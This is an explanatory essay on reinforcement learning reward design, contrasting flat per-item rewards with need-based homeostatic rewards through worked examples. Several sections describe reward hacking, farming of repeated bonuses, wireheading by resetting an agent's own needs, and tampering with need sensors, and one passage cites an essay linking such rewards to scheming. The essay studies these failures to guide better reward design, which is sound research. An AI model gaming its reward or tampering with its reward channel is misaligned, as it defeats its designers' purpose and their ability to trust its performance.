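# Reward that ignores an agent's needs: over-pursuit and need-based alternatives

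## Rewards that read an agent's needs and rewards that do not

A designer who wants an artificial agent to keep itself fed can pay it 1 point for every food item it collects, or can pay it according to how hungry it is. Under the first scheme the tenth item in a row earns as much as the first. Under the second, an item earns a lot when the agent's energy store is nearly empty, little when the store is nearly full, and perhaps less than nothing after that. ("Hungry" means only that a stored number is low. It carries no claim about feeling.)

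The flat payment of 1 point is a fixed reward, which pays the same for an outcome whatever condition the agent is in. The payment that follows hunger is a need-based reward, whose size or sign depends on what the agent currently lacks. The two may produce the same behavior at first, because a hungry agent collects food under either. They differ once the agent has had enough. Over-pursuit can then occur, meaning that the agent continues to seek an outcome after more of it has stopped serving the designer's purpose.

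### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns, through trial and error, which behavior earns the most reward. At each time step, the state describes the situation completely enough to predict what can happen next. For the foraging agent, the state would include the positions of the agent and the food. The agent picks an action, such as moving north or eating. The world then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent learns by using these rewards to adjust its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

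What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A delay of 100 steps cuts the weight of a reward to about 37% with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and to almost nothing with γ = 0.9. The optimum is the policy with the highest expected return under the reward as written, though a learning algorithm may not find it.

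Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning theory and its algorithms work with rewards from any source, provided the rewards are limited in size. They count this as a strength because the framework can cover both rewards for relieving hunger and the pull of addictive drugs, but also as a weakness because it postpones the question of what a reward should be. Researchers usually give each outcome a fixed value. Keramati and Gutkin object in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* that this misdescribes animals, because a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a sated one.

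### Needs, setpoints and drives

An agent's internal state is the set of variables that describe its condition, such as stored energy, body temperature or battery charge. Each variable has a setpoint, its target value. Bhatia and Loewenstein's *Drive States* explains the idea with a household thermostat, which turns on the heating or air conditioning when the temperature of the house differs from the temperature set on the dial. A need is the gap between a variable and its setpoint. A drive is a single number for the whole internal state. It is lowest when every variable is at its setpoint and grows as the variables move away.

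*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that if reward is the fall in drive, eating at or past the setpoint earns a negative reward, because having too much is also a deviation and raises the drive. Other need-based designs give no reward at that point, rather than a negative one.

The variables can be non-biological. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) suggests uses in transportation, manufacturing and financial modeling, where the agent may have no body. For example, a trading program's cash reserve could serve the same role as an animal's blood sugar. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also proposes making a machine's internal signals its primary source of reward, but it treats findings about animal physiology as motivation for such designs and warns against using them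 as a blueprint.

The idea that reward depends on an agent's needs is older than reinforcement learning. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome rewards an animal because it reduces a drive. A food pellet, for example, strengthens whatever the rat did to get it because the pellet relieves a bodily deficit. Critics of need-based accounts of motivation objected that animals eat and drink before any deficit is detectable, and that these accounts did not explain how an animal learns which actions relieve which deficit. Keramati and Gutkin addressed the second objection by using drive reduction as the reward in reinforcement learning and letting the algorithm discover the actions. Because the algorithm maximizes future return, it can also learn to act ahead of a deficit, which addresses the first objection.

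"Internal state" could also mean an agent's thoughts, and some researchers want rewards that depend on those. The essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* uses "behaviorist" for any reward that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. It says this covers almost every reward in the literature, including those that developers use to train language models on examples of good and bad answers. The alternative is a reward that depends on what happens inside the agent's network. The essay counts curiosity bonuses as an existing example and suggests that human social drives work in a similar way. Rewarding an agent according to its needs is a different proposal. An engineer can check a battery with a voltmeter, so a reward that depends on battery charge is still behaviorist by the essay's definition.

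The two kinds of reward can look similar. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave a simulated agent a need to explore, which falls whenever the agent sees a view that is new in the current run. This resembles curiosity, but it counts as a need because the reward formula uses only a record of past views and nothing the network has computed.

### The need as part of the state

Under a need-based reward, the same food in the same place can be highly rewarding at one moment and give no reward an hour later, which is why Keramati and Gutkin call the reward non-stationary. The reward changes in this way when the state describes just the agent's surroundings. If the state also includes the level of hunger, then "at the food, hungry" and "at the food, full" are different states, each with a fixed reward, and the reward function is an ordinary one defined over a larger set of states.

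Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could not eat while thirsty. The state consisted of two coordinates, a marker for hunger and a marker for thirst, which makes 144 combinations. The reward depended only on the two markers, so four numbers defined it. Of the 3,240 versions the researchers tried, the one that kept the agent fed for the most time steps gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state, could use this reward like any other.

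Adding three needs with ten levels each to the agent's state multiplies the number of states by a thousand, and Keramati and Gutkin concede that the combined problem may be too big to learn in practice. They also note that it could be made smaller because much of it is redundant. Where the agent ends up after a step depends on where it was, and usually not on how hungry it was. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* bases a design method on the same observation. The designer separates the rules by which internal variables change from the rules for the outside world, lets the two affect each other only at selected points, such as eating, and then defines the reward on the internal variables.

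A need-based reward therefore fits within the standard framework, but the designer still has to decide what the reward depends on and whether the agent can observe it. If the reward depends on a need that the agent cannot observe, the agent can still over-pursue. Suppose that food pays +1 when the agent is hungry and −1 when it is full, and that the agent is hungry for seven of every ten items it comes across (ignoring, for simplicity, the effect of each meal on later hunger). An agent that observes its hunger eats seven items, leaves three and earns 7. An agent that cannot observe its hunger has to treat all ten alike. It earns 4 by eating everything and 0 by eating nothing, so its best policy is to eat everything, including the three items it did not need.

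When reward depends on needs the agent can't see, memory can partly help, since an agent that remembers its recent meals can estimate how full it is. Metoyer avoided the problem by giving the agent's network the need levels as well as its view of the grid. But an agent that can see its energy level and earns a flat 1 point per item still has no reason to stop eating when full, unless overeating reduces its reward in some other way.

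*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on how brains adjust what they pursue, argues that a trained policy is specialized to the reward it was trained on, so a designer who changes the reward afterwards cannot expect the behavior to change immediately. In a comment, a reader asked why ordinary reinforcement learning could not simply learn to seek food only when the stomach is empty. The reply was that it could, if the bodily variables were added to the state. But the agent would have to learn this from experience, and an agent that never starved in training would have had no chance to learn what to do when starving.

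### Three causes of over-pursuit

An agent might collect its fiftieth food item even though its energy store is full. The reward may make endless collecting the best policy, the learning algorithm may have missed a better policy, or the signal that reports the agent's need may be wrong. The behavior alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. A designer would rewrite the reward in the first case, change the training in the second, and protect the sensor in the third.

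A reward of 1 point per item stays the same after food stops being useful, so the agent gains by fetching more as long as each item adds more reward than fetching it subtracts. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* observes that the sensible goal is usually to eat enough to get on with other things, which a flat reward per item does not express. An agent that follows such a reward to the letter is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing its purpose. In a common form called farming, the agent repeats a rewarded event to collect the reward again. Metoyer's example is an agent that must carry a key to a door and earns a bonus for picking the key up. It can drop the key and pick it up again, and if every pick-up earns the same fixed bonus, only the time available limits the total.

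Over-pursuit can also appear when it is not the optimal policy under the reward. Singh and colleagues note that, for small problems like the grid with food and water, Q-learning reaches the optimum given unlimited experience. Real agents have limited experience and much larger worlds. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, though otherwise pessimistic about what strong optimizers will do with a flawed reward, accepts that reinforcement learning does not generally find the best policy in a complex environment. An agent may then settle into a loop that yields less reward than the task it abandoned. Some of Metoyer's agents did so under a need-based reward, repeatedly picking up the key for less reward than they would have received by finishing. A researcher can detect this by calculating the reward the best available policy would receive and comparing it with the agent's. If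 the agent's reward is much lower, its behavior is not optimal under that reward function.

The remaining cause arises because a need-based reward does not read the need itself. It reads a report of the need, such as a gauge or a number in memory, and the report can be false. If the gauge sticks at empty, the agent earns a starving agent's reward for every item and eats without end, even if the reward formula is sensible and the learning flawless. Biology has a rough parallel. Bhatia and Loewenstein describe how damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a brain region important for feeling full, can lead an animal to overeat to the point of obesity. (The parallel is loose, because rats with this damage can also become fussy about their food.)

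Wireheading means acting on one's own reward channel. With need-based rewards, the obvious way to do this is to reset the needs that determine the reward. Metoyer gave agents an action that set every need to zero, which rewarded them as if they had satisfied those needs in the world. An agent that relies on such an action over-pursues the reset and may well neglect food altogether. Sources differ on how wireheading relates to reward hacking. The essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats it as a special case of reward hacking, whereas Metoyer distinguishes it from farming. The distinction is useful because a farming agent earns its reward by actually picking up a key and leaves its reward channel alone, so protecting that channel better would not stop it.

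An agent may tamper because the optimal policy includes tampering, or because it fell into tampering during learning and missed a better policy. These causes can also combine. In Metoyer's tests, the best policies found used the reset once or twice and still finished the task, but most of the trained agents failed to finish it.

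## When a fixed reward makes endless pursuit the best policy

Suppose an agent stands beside a food supply that never runs out. Each step of eating gives a reward of 1, however much the agent has already eaten, and the discount factor is 0.9. Eating forever then has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The agent can also leave to do a task. The task takes five steps without food and pays R on the fifth, after which the agent goes back to eating. The reward on the fifth step has a weight of 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and the meals that follow are worth 0.9⁵ × 10, about 5.90. Leaving is the better choice only if

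0.9⁴R + 0.9⁵ × 10 > 10,

which means that R must exceed 10(1 − 0.9⁵)/0.9⁴, or about 6.24. The agent gives up five meals, so without discounting the threshold would be 5. The other 1.24 comes from delay, since the agent would have eaten most of those meals before R arrived. Delay matters much more for long tasks: a 20-step task would have to pay about 65.

The threshold is 6.24 no matter how many meals the agent has already eaten. A fixed reward therefore causes persistence, because eating never brings the agent closer to leaving. If the task's reward is 6, the best policy is to eat forever. If it is 7, the best policy is to leave before the first meal, however empty the agent's energy store. A designer who wants the agent to eat until it is full and then go to work cannot get this by adjusting R, because no value of R makes the agent leave after the tenth meal but not before the first.

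### What the argument depends on

This persistence counts as over-pursuit only if the agent can repeat the outcome, a surplus doesn't reduce the agent's later reward, and the outcome becomes less valuable to the designer while the reward for it stays the same. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for every letter it sorts has the same incentive to continue as the eater, but it isn't over-pursuing if every sorted letter is useful.

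Small changes to the example can remove one of these conditions, and the threshold then moves a long way.

| Version of the example | The agent leaves if R exceeds |
|---|---|
| Endless food, and the agent can return to it | 6.24 |
| Only the first meal pays, and the agent has eaten it | 0 |
| Limited food | 6.24 while food remains, then 0 |
| Finishing the task ends the run | 15.24 |
| Eating on a full store is fatal, and the store is full | 1.02 |

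If only the first meal earns a reward, the agent has no reason to stay for a second. In Metoyer's experiments, agents kept repeating events for a constant bonus when every repeat was rewarded, but solved the task when each event was rewarded only once. Rewarding only the first meal requires a record of whether that meal has happened, but still ignores hunger. An agent that becomes hungry again therefore has no reason to eat.

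If food is limited, the agent stops eating only when the supply runs out, even if it has already met its need. For example, an agent that has 1,000 meals but can use only ten will eat all 1,000 before starting a task worth 6.

An agent cannot repeat a rewarded outcome that ends the run. But if finishing the task ends the run, the agent gives up all its later meals by finishing, so finishing needs a much larger reward to be worthwhile. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, which ended the game. An earlier team had trained a model on human feedback to estimate the reward. This model also rewarded reaching the top rung of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

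For the fatal version, suppose also that the agent can see its energy store, each meal raises the store by one unit, and each step without food lowers it by one. The designer need not penalize overeating, because a dead agent receives no more reward. A fatal meal is worth 1 in total, whereas waiting a step makes room for a safe meal, and alternating between waiting and eating is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), about 4.74. The best policy therefore stops at full even though every meal still gives a reward of 1. A full agent is also easy to draw away, because five steps of work make room for five more meals. But the agent only avoids death, so when left to itself it keeps its store as near the fatal level as it safely can.

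So a reward that ignores needs does not always cause over-pursuit. Over-pursuit can also happen when the reward depends on need. Suppose a meal gives a reward of 1 when the agent is hungry and 0.9 when it is full, and overeating does no harm. If the task gives a reward of 5, a full agent still does best to eat forever.

### Means that pay like ends

Food is often only a means, because the designer wants the agent fed so that it can do something else. Marklund and colleagues analyze what happens when an agent is rewarded for a means as if it were an end. Their example has three states: a common state, the means and the end. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and has a small probability ε of moving to the means at each step. At the means, the true reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move to the end. The end gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common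 state. They measure average reward per step, without discounting.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each step at the means, a twentieth of the reward at the end. The cycle then earns about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step. The best policy under this reward is to stay there forever, and its true reward of −1 per step is the lowest any policy can get.

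Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a little of a state's future value into its immediate reward has the same result if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute the problem to the agent being able to revisit the means easily but the end only rarely. They expect the same in more complex environments but leave a general theorem to later work.

Two older examples in the paper show this pattern. An agent steering a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap. Another agent, rewarded for moving a simulated bicycle closer to a goal, learned to ride around the goal without reaching it.

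The bicycle's circling has a known remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a designer can add reward for moving between states without changing the best policy, as long as the addition is a difference in potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, such as its nearness to the goal, and the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop. The bicycle would then lose as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving closer, so circling would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environments.

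The fixed reward for food fails this test. An agent that eats and returns to the state it started in has gained a reward of 1. That is acceptable if food is what the designer ultimately wants, but if food is only a means to another goal, the reward can change which policy is best.

### Hackable rewards

A flat food reward is one case of a more general mismatch between the reward a designer writes, called the proxy, and the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

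J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching between the two policies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no two policies have this property, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Suppose an agent is already full, overeating does it no harm, and a task gives a reward of 5. Under the flat reward, eating forever returns 10 and leaving for the task returns 9.19. If the true reward also gives 5 for the task but nothing for eating when full, eating forever returns 0 and leaving returns at least 3.28. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

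But almost every other pair of rewards is hackable too. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because return is linear in the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Each of these counts is multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, and the products are added up. Outside the two cases above, some small change of policy will therefore raise one return and lower the other. A need-based reward with a slightly wrong setpoint will normally be hackable too, so the definition can't be used to show that a flat reward is worse than a near miss. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice,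 since the agent may never learn the policies that would hack it.

More unhackable rewards are possible when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. They proved that useful unhackable pairs of rewards exist for any finite set of policies that are not all equivalent in what they visit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out a rare special case.

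The same paper extends the definition to errors in an agent's model of the world. An agent with the right reward might still plan to eat too much because it underestimates how much each meal fills its store. The paper proves that these errors also almost always reverse the ranking of some policies when the set of policies is large.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a less demanding definition based on a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that arise under this policy. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true return, π* is the best policy under the proxy and π_ref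 is the reference policy.

This definition fits the food example well. For a forager that is usually hungry, a point per meal correlates with the real value of eating. An agent that maximizes those points is soon full all the time, and the correlation disappears. Whether this counts as reward hacking still depends on the reference policy. Suppose the agent starts with room for ten meals and the task is again worth 5. Eating forever then has a true return of 6.51. This is hacking if the reference policy is to eat ten meals and then do the task, which returns at least 7.66, but not if it is to eat at every other step and never do the task, which returns at most 5.26.

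Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the reference policy can be chosen freely and that a single reference point gives no scale of harm. They use two reference points. The baseline value, V₀, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, and is usually much lower. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀. In their grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. By this standard, an agent that eats forever from an endless supply may waste only its own time and do no harm, unlike one that eats a town's winter stores.

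### Is this just ordinary misspecification?

A skeptic could say that none of this is specific to needs, because the designer cared about hunger but left it out of the reward, and incomplete rewards usually produce unwanted behavior. Existing classifications seem to cover this mistake already. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites one that divides proxy errors into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. A flat food reward looks like misweighting, since it rewards the right things in the wrong proportions. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that learning steadily pushes an agent to exploit any errors in its reward, in which case correcting for hunger would still leave the agent other errors to exploit.

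*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general theory of such omissions. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. The paper also gives conditions under which the person eventually becomes arbitrarily worse off than at the start. The food example has the same structure, with time as the limited resource and the task as the neglected feature.

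Over-pursuit under a fixed reward is a form of misspecification, and explaining it takes no new theory. But knowing the specific kind of misspecification affects the repair. A designer who suspects misweighting will naturally look for better weights, and no constant weights work in the basic example, because the threshold stays the same however much the agent eats. Something in the reward or the world has to change with the amount eaten. The designer also has to test the agent when it is full, since tests on hungry agents may never reveal the problem.

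Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can still benefit by revising the proxy at regular intervals, according to how resources are currently divided. A need-based reward makes a similar revision automatically, based on a gauge of the agent's needs, but the revision still has to be the right one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though the agent cares about every feature that people care about.

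## Paying for the reduction of a need

The flat food reward fails because it stays the same however much the agent has eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead set the reward equal to the fall in the agent's drive. Let h₁, …, h_N be the agent's internal variables and h₁*, …, h_N* their setpoints. The drive of an internal state H is

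D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the designer chooses the numbers n and m. A step that takes the internal state from H to H′ earns the drive-reduction reward

r = D(H) − D(H′).

With a single need, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the square of the deficit. An agent that is four units short of food then has a drive of 16, and if each meal supplies one unit, its meals earn less and less:

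| Meal | Deficit before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The four positive rewards add up to 16, the starting drive. The fifth meal leaves the agent one unit over its setpoint and gives it a reward of −1.

Suppose this agent can also do the five-step task from the flat-reward example once, that γ = 0.9, and that its deficit doesn't change during the task. It does better to eat a meal before the task if the task's reward R is less than 6.24 times the reward for the meal. The thresholds for the four meals are about 43.7, 31.2, 18.7 and 6.24. If R is 6, the agent eats until it is full, then does the task. If R is 20, it eats two meals, does the task, then eats the other two. A full agent does the task right away for any positive R. No choice of R could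 produce this behavior under the flat reward.

Because the formula treats a surplus like a deficit, an agent two units over its setpoint earns 3 by shedding one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) contrasts this with a drive that counts only deficits, which gives a sated agent no reason to move back toward hunger. A deficit-only drive may suit a battery or a cash reserve, where a surplus does no harm. But the fifth meal then earns 0 instead of −1, so a full agent is indifferent to more food, and even a tiny extra reward for eating would make it continue.

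### The shape of the drive

The exponents determine how the reward responds to the size of a meal and to the agent's other needs. Keramati and Gutkin claim that the reward has four properties when n > m > 1 and every variable stays below its setpoint. They chose this shape to fit known animal behavior, so the properties are weak evidence for the theory.

The table shows two of the properties. A larger meal gives more reward than a smaller one, and the same meal gives more reward when the agent is hungrier. The first property holds only up to the setpoint. For the agent with a deficit of 4, a single meal of four units gives a reward of 16, one of six units gives 12, and one of eight units gives nothing, because it leaves the agent as far above the setpoint as it was below.

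The third property is risk aversion. Two units of food for certain give this agent a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none gives an average reward of 8, although the expected amount of food is the same. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started at its setpoint and could move between two compartments, one with a steady supply and one with a variable supply. Both supplied, on average, what the agent used up. The agent learned to prefer the steady compartment because frequent small deviations raise the drive less than rare large ones.

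The fourth property is competition between needs, in which a large deficit in one need reduces the reward for relieving another. For food and water with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the two deficits. If the agent has enough water, cutting its food deficit from 2 to 1 lowers the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. If its water deficit is 3, the same meal lowers the drive from about 9.85 to 9.06, a reward of only 0.79. Cutting the water deficit from 3 to 2 instead would give a reward of 4.19, so the agent has a strong reason to drink first.

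If m = 1, the drive is a plain sum with one term for each need, so the needs do not interact. When the agent eats, the water term is the same in the old and new drives and cancels in the subtraction. The agent still has a reason to attend to the larger deficit, since a unit of relief brings more reward there, but thirst does not make food less rewarding. The squared drive in the table therefore has only three of the four properties. Metoyer used a squared drive with three needs, so relieving one of them brought the same reward whatever the levels of the other two.

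It's worth checking the formula's exponents before using it, because the published versions differ. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper uses the same formula but gives the condition as m > n > 2. With n = 3 and m = 4, which satisfy that condition, reducing a deficit from 4 to 3 would earn only 0.55, while reducing it from 1 to 0 would earn 1, so hunger would make food less rewarding. The 2014 paper corrects the condition but prints the inequality for competition with the wrong sign. Yoshida and colleagues print the right sign but swap the letters m and n.

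Ordinary straight-line distance (n = m = 2) also does not meet the condition. With one need, every unit up to the setpoint then gives the same reward. When a second need is unmet, food is again more rewarding to a hungrier agent. With a water deficit of 3, cutting the food deficit from 4 to 3 gives a reward of 0.76, while cutting it from 1 to 0 gives 0.16.

### Maximizing reward and minimizing drive

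A reward for each step does not by itself say what the agent will do over a long run. Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem says that, with discounting, the policy that maximizes the sum of drive-reduction rewards is the policy that minimizes the sum of drives. If the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on, the return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as a cost and once, slightly discounted, as a gain. D₁, for example, has a total weight of −1 + γ. Collecting the terms gives

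G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its future drives. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. The same algebra works for an endless run if the drive stays bounded.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* treats the regulation of needs as one of a wider class of problems and derives the reward that turns such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning. It finds that this reward is the one Keramati and Gutkin had designed.

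The algebra does not depend on the shape of D, so the theorem is general, but this also limits what it can guarantee. The theorem still holds for a drive with a badly chosen setpoint, and an agent with such a drive will do its best to stay at the wrong level.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate drives cancel, so the return is D₀ minus the final drive. An agent that starts four units short of the setpoint earns 16 by eating its way back, whether it eats at once or first starves itself to a deficit of 10. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking between two fixed points on a hill, where the net change in height is the same on every route. With discounting, early reductions in drive count for more, so the agent does best by reducing its drive quickly and keeping it at its minimum for as long as possible.

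They use this to explain why animals discount future rewards at all, since an animal that did not discount would have no reason to prefer the safe route. But the conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, it would prefer the safe route in any run of fixed length, even without discounting. The argument explains discounting only if brains compute reward as a change in drive.

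Because the theorem concerns the whole sum, the best policy may raise the drive for a while. Suppose an agent at its setpoint sees a signal that its temperature is about to drop by two degrees. If it does nothing, its squared drive is 0 and then 4, for a discounted sum of 3.6. If it first warms itself by one degree, its squared drive is 1 at both steps, and the discounted sum is 1.9. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of this kind, a cue signaled a dose of alcohol that would cool the body, and the agents learned to start warming themselves at the cue. An agent that expects a food shortage may likewise eat past its setpoint. One extra meal is weak evidence of over-pursuit, since it may lower the discounted sum by preventing a larger deficit.

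A learning algorithm may not find the best policy, but in a very simple world one came close. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its setpoint and let it move one unit up or down in each trial. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. In a second test, with 100,000 agents and 1,500 trials, their average position settled at the setpoint and the largest deviation was 61 units. At first the agents moved at random, so long runs in one direction were rare, and each step away from the setpoint brought a negative reward that made another such step less likely. The agents stayed within bounds even without discounting, where the theorem does not apply. This protection depends on harm arriving gradually, so it would not help if the first mistake were fatal.

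In the original theory, an agent that reaches its setpoint can stay there by doing nothing, because its internal state changes only when it acts. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie et al., 2021) gives the agent a body whose needs grow all the time. It also replaces separate time steps with continuous time and defines reward as the rate at which the drive falls. The return then equals the current drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, maximizing the return still minimizes the discounted total of future drive. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava et al., 2024) tests the continuous version on a simulated agent with two resources to keep in balance.

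### A shaping term and a small penalty

The theorem is closely related to the remedy for the circling bicycle. Write D for the drive before a step and D′ for the drive after it. The reward for the step splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′.

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with the potential Φ = −D, which is highest when every need is met. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. Since Φ(s) is minus the drive here, the value of every action rises by the current drive. The best policy therefore depends on the other part, a penalty at each step of (1 − γ) times the next drive, together with any task reward.

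*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is too strong to say, as some do, that shaping gives no reward around a loop. Individual steps can earn shaping reward, but its discounted sum is the same for every policy, so looping cannot raise it. For example, when γ = 0.9, an agent that sits still with a drive of 1 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from shaping at every step. The running penalty subtracts the same 0.1, so the total is 0, as it should be when the drive has not changed.

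If drive reduction is the agent's only reward, the small size of the penalty doesn't matter, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. It does matter once the designer adds a reward for a task. If the agent neglects a drive of 16 for ten steps and then removes it completely, it loses about 10.4 in discounted reward with γ = 0.9, compared with removing the drive immediately, but only about 1.5 with γ = 0.99. A designer who raises the discount factor to help the agent plan further ahead therefore also weakens its incentive to meet its needs promptly. The loss from never reducing the drive is 16 for both values of γ.

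If needs matter only because they help the agent learn some other task, the designer can use D − γD′, which guides learning without changing the best policy. D − D′ also includes the running penalty, which is necessary if the agent is meant to look after itself.

All of this assumes that the run never ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives that if an episode ends after T steps, shaping changes the return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γᵀΦ(s_T) can depend on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of the last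 state to zero.

Setting the final potential to zero would be a mistake for an agent whose needs matter in their own right, because it also sets the final drive to zero. If death ended the episode, a starving agent would earn a reward for dying. If the designer keeps the true final drive, the last term in the return is −γ^(T−1)D_T, which equals what the agent would lose by staying at that drive forever, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode. But with γ = 0.99, the final drive counts about 100 times as much as the drive one step earlier, so an agent that can see a time limit coming has an incentive to postpone its meals until just before the limit.

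### The cap on total reward

With the final term included, the return over an episode of T steps is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T.

A drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ cannot raise the total, and the drive-reduction return cannot exceed the starting drive. Metoyer states this as a proposition that holds for every policy, any episode length and any discount factor above 0 and up to 1. It holds even if the agent can reset its own needs, because a reset only makes the next drive zero, a value it could have taken anyway. In Metoyer's setup, each of the three needs started at 0.5, so the starting drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An episode in which the agent never finished the task could therefore earn at most 0.75 in total, but many trained agents still abandoned the task.

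The cap removes the main incentive for farming. Take an agent with a deficit of 1 and γ = 0.9 that eats, lets the deficit return, eats again and so on. Its rewards alternate between 1 and −1, and its return is

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53.

If the agent eats once and stays at the setpoint, it earns 1. A full agent would reduce its total reward by making itself hungry to eat again, since it would lose 1 now and gain 0.9 a step later.

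An agent whose needs keep growing may still go through this cycle because it cannot stay at the setpoint. It then receives positive rewards for as long as it lives, each balanced by the negative rewards it received while the need was growing. The cap limits the sum of the rewards, not their number. It sets no lower limit, so an agent that neglects a fast-growing need can have a return far below zero.

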